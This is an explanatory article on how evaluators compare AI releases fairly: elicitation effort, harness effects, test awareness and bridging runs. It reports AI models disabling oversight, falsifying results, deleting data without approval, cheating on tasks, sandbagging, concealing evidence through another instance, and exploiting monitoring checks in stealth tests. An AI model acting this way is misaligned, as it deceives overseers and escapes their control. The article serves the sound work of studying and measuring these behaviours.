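With enough work on both, the new model is about 4 points better.

**Equal staff hours** are simple to plan and check. But staff already know how the old model's relatives fail, and they have to work out the new one's failures from scratch. Say each revision takes 8 hours for the old model and 16 for the new. Forty hours then allow five revisions of the old model's harness and two of the new one's, and the new model appears 20 points worse. Equal hours also leave out the time spent on the shared harness before counting began, most of which benefited the old model.

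**Giving each model an equal number of revisions** accounts for the slower work. But after three revisions each, the new model is at 48% and the old one at 53%, so the new model still appears 5 points worse. The count is also easy to manipulate, because "one revision" can mean rewording a sentence or rebuilding the whole harness.

**Stopping when revisions stop helping** lets the amount of work depend on the model. If staff stop after the first revision that gains less than 2 points, they stop after the second revision for both models, which is too early for the new model and leaves it at 34%. If they wait for two such revisions in a row, they stop at 53% for the old model and 58% for the new, which is close to the truth. The old model then takes three revisions and 24 hours of work. The new one takes six revisions and 96 hours, but two people have only about 48 working hours in a three-day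 window.

A rule based on points also needs a lot of data. With 60 runs on the dev set and a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so staff couldn't reliably detect a 2-point gain. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 625 runs per revision, even if the runs were independent.

METR's guidelines avoid this problem by basing the stopping rule on types of failure. Before stopping, evaluators must fix every spurious failure they found on the dev set or decide to patch it by hand. They must also address all the major types of failure, or address the five most important and find new types appearing in their place. In the GPT-4o review, the five most common types accounted for about 74% of the failures, so addressing five types would deal with most of them.

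This version works best for an unfamiliar model, because staff have to study how that model fails instead of reusing its predecessor's list of fixes. Under this rule, elicitation of o1-preview was clearly unfinished when METR's access ended, however many hours had gone into it, because many potentially fixable failures remained. But the rule depends on judgment about which failures are major and what counts as addressing one. A model that deliberately underperforms could also produce failures that look real, leading staff to stop too soon.

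The fairest comparison would apply the same failure-based rule to both models and report the hours and revisions each one took. If testing time runs out first, the evaluators can list the failure types they hadn't dealt with. Readers would then know that the new model's score is probably too low relative to the old one's, but not by how much.

### A sample effort log

Readers can't tell from a pass rate how much a model would gain from more engineering, as the AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out. They can get some idea from a log of revisions, which shows whether scores were still rising when the work stopped. The invented log below covers five days' work on a new model. Staff also tried most of the changes on the old model, as METR did with its o1-preview harness.

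| Day | Staff hours | Failure on the dev set | Change | New model | Old model | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | – | None: old model's harness | 38% | 52% | – |
| 1 | 5 | Spurious: long replies get cut off | Longer timeout | 45% | 52% | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | Spurious: waits for a user's approval | Instructions explain that no user is present | 56% | 54% | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | Spurious: garbles the file editor's format | Different editor | 63% | 51% | New model only |
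| 4 | 14 | Tradeoff: checks every step and runs out of tokens | Reminders to work faster | 62% | 55% | No |
| 5 | 12 | Real: misreads technical specifications | Separate planning step | 64% | Not tried | No |

In the old harness, the new model scores 14 points lower than the old one. With the changes that staff kept for each model, it scores 9 points higher on the dev set (63% against 54%). The last two changes made almost no difference to the new model's score, which suggests that the easy gains had run out. But those differences of a point or two could easily be noise, so the log should also include the number of runs behind each score.

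Some information belongs in the log only once per model:

- Which models staff developed the starting harness on, and roughly how long that took.
- Who did the work, and whether they had tested the previous release.
- Any advice from the developer about prompts, tools or settings.
- Why the work stopped, and which types of failure remained.
- How many test runs staff repaired, repeated or counted as successes, with the score before and after.

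METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try. Once the model is public, that team is not limited to the original access window, and any improvement it finds is a minimum estimate of the elicitation gap in the first test. Repeating this check on the old model would show whether the two gaps were similar.

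## Running scheming tests in a short window

Evaluators can't simply reuse the methods they used to set a model's harness and budget when they test whether it schemes. A new prompt that raises the score usually improves the measurement in a capability test, but in a propensity test it may make the model more inclined to misbehave. The higher rate is then no better an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in the original situation.

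An evaluator may tell an agent that no user is present so that it doesn't wait for approval. This helps the agent finish a software task, but in a test of whether it will switch off a monitoring system, the instruction also suggests that nobody is watching. If the evaluator adds the instruction for a new release but not for the old one, the two models are tested under different incentives to misbehave.

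### How prompts, tools and settings change behaviour

Some of Apollo Research's early tests measured only capability. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes 14 tasks that Apollo used to test OpenAI's model. In some, GPT-4o had to notice that it couldn't solve a problem without modifying itself or a future copy of itself, and then make the change. In others, it had to create or exploit false beliefs. GPT-4o answered questions about other people's beliefs well but did poorly when it had to use that reasoning as an agent, and Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming. More elicitation would have improved these tests, since they measured what GPT-4o could do.

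Apollo's in-context scheming experiments, published later in 2024 and presented in Meinke's talk, are harder to classify. Apollo gave models a goal and let them discover from files that their developers wanted something else. When the prompt also told the models to pursue their goal above everything else, several leading models schemed, for example by disabling oversight. Scheming was rare, but still occurred, when the prompt only stated the goal. Results with the stronger prompt mostly show that the models were able to scheme, while results with the milder one are more informative about how they might behave in ordinary use.

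Apollo Research found the same sensitivity when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) significantly influenced deception, giving the example of a strong goal statement beginning "Your only goal is X". GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements or broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool, although it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier o3.

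Prompts that make an agent more persistent can also make it behave worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given the openings of real coding sessions from inside OpenAI and continued them. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system, though the rates stayed low. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, and has seen stronger effects with system prompts that emphasise persistence. An evaluator might well add such a prompt to stop an agent from giving up too early.

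Models may also differ in how strongly they respond to the same wording. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to "do what it takes to maximize profits". Opus 4.6 set a record score, but it colluded on prices and lied to a customer about a refund, and did such things more often than earlier models. Anthropic isn't certain how much the wording contributed, but it advises developers to be more careful with such prompts for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessors.

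Tools can change what a model is willing to do without changing its abilities. When Anthropic gave its models a simulated desktop with ordinary office software, it saw kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. For example, Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for making mustard gas in a spreadsheet. Access to a spreadsheet doesn't add to a model's knowledge of chemistry, so the setting presumably made it less likely to refuse. Opus 4.5 gave similar results on the desktop, so an evaluator who tested one model there and the other in text could have reported a difference between releases that Anthropic didn't find when it tested both on the desktop.

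The reasoning setting can move capability and propensity in opposite directions. Anthropic found that turning off extended thinking, or setting the effort to low, made Opus 4.6 more likely to comply with harmful requests. Either change would normally lower a model's score on difficult tasks.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports on Gram, a system in which an automated auditor builds simulated workplaces and gives a model opportunities for sabotage. Google's Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios, and in up to 8% with a red-teaming version of the auditor. In one scenario, the model reviews code changes that include an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming, which a misaligned model would have reason to find an excuse to undo. The testers also added prompts that gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models, or encouraged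 it to act on its own initiative. If one release were tested with the ordinary auditor and the next with the red-teaming auditor, measured misbehaviour could triple even if nothing about the model had changed.

### Choosing conditions and counting runs

Evaluators can address much of this by choosing a few test conditions in advance, testing both releases under each one, and reporting the results for each condition separately. The invented figures below show the share of runs in which a model acts covertly without being detected.

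| Condition | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task prompt | 1% | 1% |
| Strongly stated goal | 12% | 35% |
| Explicit instruction to act covertly | 60% | 62% |

The bottom row tests capability, and the two models do about equally well on it, so the increase in the middle row is unlikely to come from greater ability. The new model is probably more willing to act covertly when its prompt puts one goal above everything else. An evaluator couldn't separate these explanations without the bottom row. Like other capability tests, the test in that row works best with a version of the model that rarely refuses.

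The ordinary prompt is the closest of the three to real use, but it needs the most runs. If a model misbehaves in 2% of independent runs, an evaluator needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. At a rate of 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. Distinguishing a model with a 2% rate from one with a 4% rate takes roughly 1,100 runs of each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating one scenario 1,000 times isn't enough, because the result might hold only for that scenario. When time is short, evaluators learn more from running many scenarios a few times each than from repeating a few.

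Scheming tests can run quickly if the endpoint allows it. Building scenarios that are believable to a new model takes evaluators much longer, and they can't be sure that last year's scenarios still work.

### Google DeepMind's stealth tests

Google DeepMind avoids part of the propensity problem by assigning the bad behaviour. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes stealth challenges, in which a model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the highest score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them.

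The situational-awareness challenges test whether a model can reason about itself as a program running in a particular setting. In one, the model's configuration limits how much it can write at a time, but its task requires a longer answer, so the model has to notice the limit and edit its own configuration.

Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational-awareness challenges, performing much like the Gemini 2.5 models overall. It did notably better than those models on two situational-awareness challenges, one about reading logs and one about approved directories, but much worse on a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level at which it might significantly undermine human control.

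Testing conditions within this comparison were fairly even. Google DeepMind made 50 attempts with every model except Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and used harnesses that prompted the model to reason step by step and reflect. The number of attempts matters most when a single success counts as solving a challenge, as in Google DeepMind's hacking tests.

The Gemini 3 Pro scores come from an earlier version of the model. Google DeepMind expected the final version to perform similarly because other tests had shown no material change in capability. That expectation is reasonable, but those tests may not have covered stealth. The transcripts behind the large drop on Oversight Pattern are also worth reading, since a newer model may have refused or misunderstood the devious objective.

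A developer's judgment of risk can depend on these scores. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this might affect users, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. If weak elicitation had lowered the model's scores on those capabilities, there would be less reason to consider severe harm very unlikely.

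Outsiders have less to compare for the next release, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro on its misalignment tests but gave no details. Readers therefore can't check whether the harness or the number of attempts changed.

Google DeepMind has since changed the thresholds as well. Version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026 on the company's *Frontier Safety* page, added a lower level for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that such levels cover harm that is significant but not severe. A later Gemini model could reach this level with the same abilities as a model that reached no level under the old framework.

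### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing assessment

In preliminary tests during its short time with Opus 4.6, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo judged that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo stated in a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

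A low rate of misbehaviour is evidence against scheming only if the model had chances to misbehave that it might have thought were real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, and that a well-behaved model passes a set of tests 99% of the time. If a schemer who doesn't recognise the tests passes 40% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of scheming from 10% to about 4%. If a schemer who recognises the tests passes 98% of the time, a pass only cuts it to 9.9%. The preliminary tests could perhaps rule out a model that misbehaves openly even when it knows people are watching, but a competent schemer would behave well in that situation.

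A chart of Apollo's results across releases should have a gap at Opus 4.6, because a zero would make the model look safer than predecessors that Apollo did assess. Ignoring the gap can also mislead, because Apollo stopped testing when the model kept recognising its tests. If later models do so more often, the published results will increasingly come from the models that recognise tests least often.

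The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 4.6 briefly and did report findings. It asked a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and compared the model with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It found no sabotage. It warned that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when highly confident of getting away with it, and that evaluation awareness made the result harder to interpret.

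The institute measured that awareness in several ways.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out which of two conversations is the test, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single test conversation as a test, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising tests. The single-conversation figures could partly reflect a greater readiness to call anything a test. The paired comparison is less affected by this, because the model has to choose one of the two conversations and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

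Apollo, meanwhile, found that the same model often mentioned being tested. The two organisations used different scenarios and may have tested different checkpoints, so their findings don't contradict each other. But they show that how often a model mentions being tested depends heavily on the test. An evaluator comparing two releases therefore can't use one organisation's figure for the old release and another's for the new one.

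### Awareness in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo also measured how often OpenAI's recent models said they were in an alignment test. OpenAI published the figures in two system cards, and the two sets don't form a single series.

| Published with | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 17.3% | 22.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 43% | 16% |

Most or all of these figures come from pre-release checkpoints. Taking each model's figure from its own card gives a fall from 22.1% to 16%. The later card's fall from 43% to 16% is a better comparison because Apollo presented those two figures together. The checkpoint, the mix of scenarios or the grading may explain why GPT-5.5 has 22.1% in one card and 43% in the other. In the earlier card, OpenAI counts awareness graded "moderate-or-higher", and a stricter or looser cut-off would change the figure.

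OpenAI notes that a fall could mean that Sol is less aware of being tested or that its awareness is less visible. The second possibility is realistic, because Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less but recognised them better when the institute tested it.

OpenAI's own measurements are also inconclusive. It uses a monitoring model to look for "metagaming", a broader category than evaluation awareness that covers reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. At matched reasoning effort, Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5. The rate was highest on tests such as impossible coding tasks and close to zero on realistic conversations and coding sessions. Realistic material may therefore reduce metagaming more than any change of prompt, but outside evaluators seldom have a company's private traffic to build it from.

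Deliberate concealment seems a less likely reason for the fall. When OpenAI instructed Sol to control some feature of its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Sol succeeded in only 1.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. These tests measured control only when the model was told to exercise it, and a model may behave differently unprompted. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, even if it isn't trying to conceal anything.

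Awareness can change a measured rate of misbehaviour even if a model's underlying inclinations stay the same. If a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, then:

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose two releases of a model both misbehave in 1% of runs when they recognise the test and in 10% when they don't. If the old release recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8.2%. If the new one recognises 70%, its measured rate is 3.7%. The new release appears to misbehave less than half as often, although both would misbehave at the same rate in situations they took to be real.

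Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognised a test, but sometimes misbehaved because of it. Sol often guessed wrong about what a test was for, and in one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance it was completely mistaken in about 70% of samples. A model that misreads what the evaluators want may behave worse as a result, so evaluators can't correct for awareness by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

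Evaluators can report the rate separately for runs with and without signs of test awareness. This helps, but in some of the runs without signs, the model will still have recognised the test without saying so. Anthropic repeated some of its own tests of Opus 4.6 while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. An evaluator who can only send requests to an endpoint cannot do this.

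### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's inclinations can also distort an ordinary capability score. When METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than for any public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

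METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve tasks it may not have tried to solve honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with skills the task wasn't meant to test. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks.

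Applying METR's standard rule to both releases doesn't make the comparison fair if one cheats more. For example, two models might each be able to solve 60% of tasks honestly, but the old one never cheats while the new one cheats on a randomly chosen quarter of its attempts. The new model scores 45% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts where it cheated gives the correct 60%, but only because the cheating was random. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, excluding those attempts will make it look better than it is.

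METR believes that a harness's prompts and a task's wording can influence how often a model cheats. Adding a sentence that forbids exploits might therefore raise Sol's score under the standard rule without any change in its ability. This would be sensible elicitation as long as the old model gets the same sentence. But the original runs are worth keeping, because a model's readiness to cheat when nobody has explicitly forbidden it is relevant to scheming. METR lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among Sol's undesirable propensities.

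METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests cannot settle the question, because settling it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

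### Harness effects on safety benchmarks

The studies above mostly varied prompts or settings one at a time and in different models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) varied the harness in a controlled experiment with 60,112 scored answers. He tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses.

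On average, ReAct and a multi-agent harness each lowered the safety score by only 0.8 percentage points, while the third harness, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and combines the answers.

The question format may explain much of the map-reduce result. When the harness split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies of the model answered an open-ended question instead. Gringras found that switching between the two formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. The formats also used different scoring methods, so this gap reflects how the answers were measured and doesn't show that the models became less safe.

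He then ran a smaller experiment that kept the question format constant. Its harness gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers counted as safe or correct with the harness, and the same number did without it. With open-ended questions, the figures were 837 with the harness and 843 without. The harness effect had almost disappeared, although this harness changed the task less than map-reduce did because each copy saw the full question.

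The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The choice of harness would therefore shift a comparison of those two models by 35.6 points. Gringras concludes that developers have to test safety in each configuration.

These results apply only in part to scheming tests. Gringras did not test scheming, and says nobody should assume that scheming tests are insensitive to format. His benchmarks use short-answer questions, so the harness mainly affects how the model reads a question. In an agentic scheming test, the harness also provides the means to misbehave, such as a command line or access to log files, and determines what the model can find out about its overseers. The near-zero effect therefore does not justify changing the harness between releases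 when testing for scheming.

His explanation for map-reduce applies more widely, because a harness can remove information without the evaluator noticing. In a long scheming test, for example, it might summarise the history and leave out the email from which the model learned that its developers planned to replace it. The model would then have no reason to scheme, and the evaluator would count the run as good behaviour. Evaluators can guard against this by checking a sample of runs to confirm that the important facts were still in the model's context when it made its choice.

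The scoring method needs the same care. Gringras used a language model to judge answers, and found that a simpler keyword-based method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Scheming tests also rely on automated judges, for instance to flag outputs that express suspicion of a test. If the judge has changed since the old release, evaluators can rescore the old transcripts with the new judge without using any of their testing time on the new model.

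### Deliberate underperformance

Ordinary elicitation assumes that the model is trying to succeed. Better tools, clearer instructions and larger budgets help such a model score higher, but a model that intends to score 40% can use them to hit 40% more reliably. Its score will level off as the budget grows, and revising the harness further won't raise it, so elicitation will seem complete.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly and checking whether its accuracy drops. Apollo found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed. Apollo noted that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model it had tested that did not sandbag on any task in this group. In one test, GPT-5.5 got 99.6% of the answers right despite an incentive to score below 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy also did not drop in a similar test.

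GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the incentive itself evidently revealed the test. The model showed signs of knowing that it was in an alignment test in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in none without it. It explicitly named a "sandbagging/deception eval" in some samples. We can conclude that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions and chose to, but not what it would do if it believed the incentive was real.

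This method also works best on questions that evaluators know the model can answer. A model that underperforms with or without a special incentive to do so shows no drop in score. Accuracy near 100% rules out this kind of underperformance, but a score of 40% on a difficult hacking test doesn't, and hidden ability would matter most on such tests.

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model is unwilling to show. Evaluators train the model on examples of correct solutions, which makes similar solutions more likely whatever the model was aiming for before, and then test it on tasks that were not in the training examples. If a few examples greatly improve its performance on those tasks, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it.

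The method depends on good examples. Evaluators have none for tasks they can't solve themselves, and a model trained to imitate mediocre solutions may produce mediocre work. They can instead reward the model for successful attempts, which requires only a way to check the answer. But if the model never makes a serious attempt, they have no successes to reward. A model might also learn to do well on tasks that resemble the training examples and continue to underperform on others.

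Fine-tuning can also overstate a model's original ability, because enough training teaches new skills. Giving both releases the same training helps control for this. Suppose the old model's score rises from 50% to 54% and the new one's from 52% to 75%. The new model's original score probably understated its ability by much more, unless the new model learns faster. The cause could be sandbagging, but it could equally be an unfamiliar answer format that the model learned during training. Training also changes a model's inclinations, so the fine-tuned version's behavior is weak evidence of how often the original would scheme.

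In a short window, outside evaluators may be unable to fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning requires time to prepare examples and access to either the model's weights or a training service from the developer. With only an endpoint, they can still compare results across tasks of different difficulty, and read the model's reasoning if the developer provides it. If the model fails easy steps in a hacking test after completing the same steps in ordinary software work, they can investigate that discrepancy.

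## Checking whether a reported jump is real

When a new release scores far above its predecessor, evaluators can find out how much of the difference comes from the testing, as long as they can still run both models. They do this with bridging runs, which test the old model under the new conditions or the new model under the old ones. The check has four steps:

1. List every condition that differs between the two tests, including the tasks and their scoring, the harness and its tools, the budget, the number of attempts, the reasoning setting, the checkpoint, and the calculation that turns runs into a score.
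2. Make the bridging runs, keeping everything else the same.
3. Split the difference between the scores into a part that comes with the model, a part that comes with the conditions, and a part that appears only when the two are combined.
4. State what remains unexplained.

Repeating the old model's original test on a sample of tasks also helps. If the model scored 40% on those tasks last year and scores 44% now, the 4-point difference comes from either chance or a change missing from the list.

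Only the new model's runs have to fit into the access window. The old model is usually public, so its bridging runs can wait until the window has closed.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator tested the old model in one harness and the new model in another, and then made both bridging runs.

| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
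| New model | 48% | 70% | 22 points |
| Gain from the model | 8 points | 18 points | |

The headline scores are 40% and 70%, a jump of 30 points. But the new model is only 8 points better than the old one in the old harness, and 18 points better in the new harness. The difference between those two gains, 10 points, is the interaction. The full jump splits like this:

30 = 8 (model, in the old harness) + 12 (harness, with the old model) + 10 (interaction)

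The interaction might arise because the new harness includes a note-taking tool that only the new model uses well. Those 10 points appear only when the new model and new harness are used together, so there is no single correct figure for the model's share. Counting the model change first attributes 8 points to the model and 22 to the harness, while counting the harness change first attributes 18 to the model and 12 to the harness. Both splits add up to 30, and the scores give no reason to prefer either.

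Averaging the two orders gives the model 13 points and the harness 17. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It splits the interaction equally between the model and the harness, which is a convention rather than a finding. It also gives both harnesses equal weight. If nobody will use the old harness again, 18 points is the more useful figure. If the developer still runs its internal agents in the old harness, 8 points better describes the change there. Publishing all four scores lets readers calculate whichever figure fits their case.

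Comparing scores from different harnesses in the same table can also hide a gain. Suppose the evaluator has retested the old model in the new harness but has time to run the new model only in the old one. The old model then scores 52% and the new one 48%, so the new release looks 4 points worse even though it is better in either harness. Similarly, when METR first compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 looked slightly weaker until it had its own harness.

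The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. A rise from 10% to 20% is 9 points smaller than a rise from 50% to 69%, but both multiply the odds of success by 2.25, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. In the example above, the new model multiplies the odds by 1.4 in the old harness and by 2.2 in the new one, so there is an interaction on both scales.

Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 100 independent runs behind each of the four scores, the standard error is about 5 points for a score, 7 for a gain and 10 for the interaction, so an interaction of 10 points could easily be chance. Four times as many runs would halve these errors. Using the same tasks for all four scores and comparing results task by task also helps, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

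Very small bridging runs can mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 points, but that was a difference of only four tasks, and the noise from attempting each task once was about 13 points.

If the harness, budget and tasks have all changed, testing both models under every combination of old and new conditions takes 16 sets of runs. Testing both models under all the old conditions and again under all the new ones takes only four. This separates the effect of the model from the effect of the testing conditions, but doesn't show which change in the conditions mattered.

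### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR changed its testing software and its tasks at the same time. It moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the AI Security Institute. It also added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228, and revised 53 others. Many of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

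METR had published estimates for 33 models and made new ones for 14 of them. It did not re-estimate the rest because developers had withdrawn some, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. The table gives several of the 50% time horizons that METR published under both versions.

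| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

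Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but those were wide. GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

Mixing figures from the two versions can make an advance look much larger or smaller than it does in either version alone. GPT-5's horizon is 1.5 times o3's in the old version and 1.8 times in the new one. But GPT-5's new figure is 2.3 times o3's old one, and its old figure is only 1.1 times o3's new one.

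The doubling time among models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence that the long-run trend is robust, because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

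METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both pieces of software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

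The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Moving to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks therefore account for o3's increase whichever change is made first, but the size of their effect depends on the order. Neither change affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon much.

METR concluded that the new software, Inspect, explains a relatively small share of the changes overall. For GPT-4o, though, switching to Inspect reduced the horizon about as much as changing the tasks did. This comparison is rough because the figures are small, rounded and noisy.

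METR also compared five models' success rates in Vivaria and Inspect on each of the old tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, possibly because its prompts suited them. The confidence intervals alone would not have revealed this, since o3's ran from 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and from 39 to 150 in Inspect. Those intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks, which was the same for both.

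GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55%, the most in the table, but METR published no separate runs that would show how much of the rise came from the tasks, the software or chance. There is also no direct evidence of how much the horizons of the 19 models without new estimates would have changed. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were withdrawn, but only in Vivaria. Evaluators who expect to change their tests can also run the new tasks on models that are due to be withdrawn.

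### Changes in the calculation

A score can also change without any new runs. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in fitting its success curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Comparing an old model's uncorrected figure with a new model's corrected one would therefore understate the improvement. Differences in calculation are the easiest to remove, because evaluators can recalculate both scores from stored results even if the old model is no longer available.

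A model's time horizon can fall even when its results improve, because the horizon is calculated from a fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves would reduce recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

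These changes generally stay within METR's confidence intervals. But a main contributor to the time-horizon method, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Comparing success rates on individual tasks, which don't depend on the curve, is a useful check before treating a jump in horizon as a jump in ability.

### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

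If exact scores depend so much on the testing, the order of the models may be more reliable. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found some support for this while studying whether a small selection of tasks could predict an agent's result on the whole benchmark. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. In the most relevant test, he chose the tasks using agents in some harnesses and predicted the results of agents in a harness he had left out.

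The predicted rankings were much more reliable than the predicted scores. Across all the data splits, the correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.90 to 0.96. For agents in a new harness it was 0.92, and the predictions ordered about 90% of pairs correctly. But they explained only 65% of the variation in those agents' scores, compared with 90% when the examples could include other agents in the same harness. These figures use the best way of selecting tasks for each benchmark, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy of the predictions.

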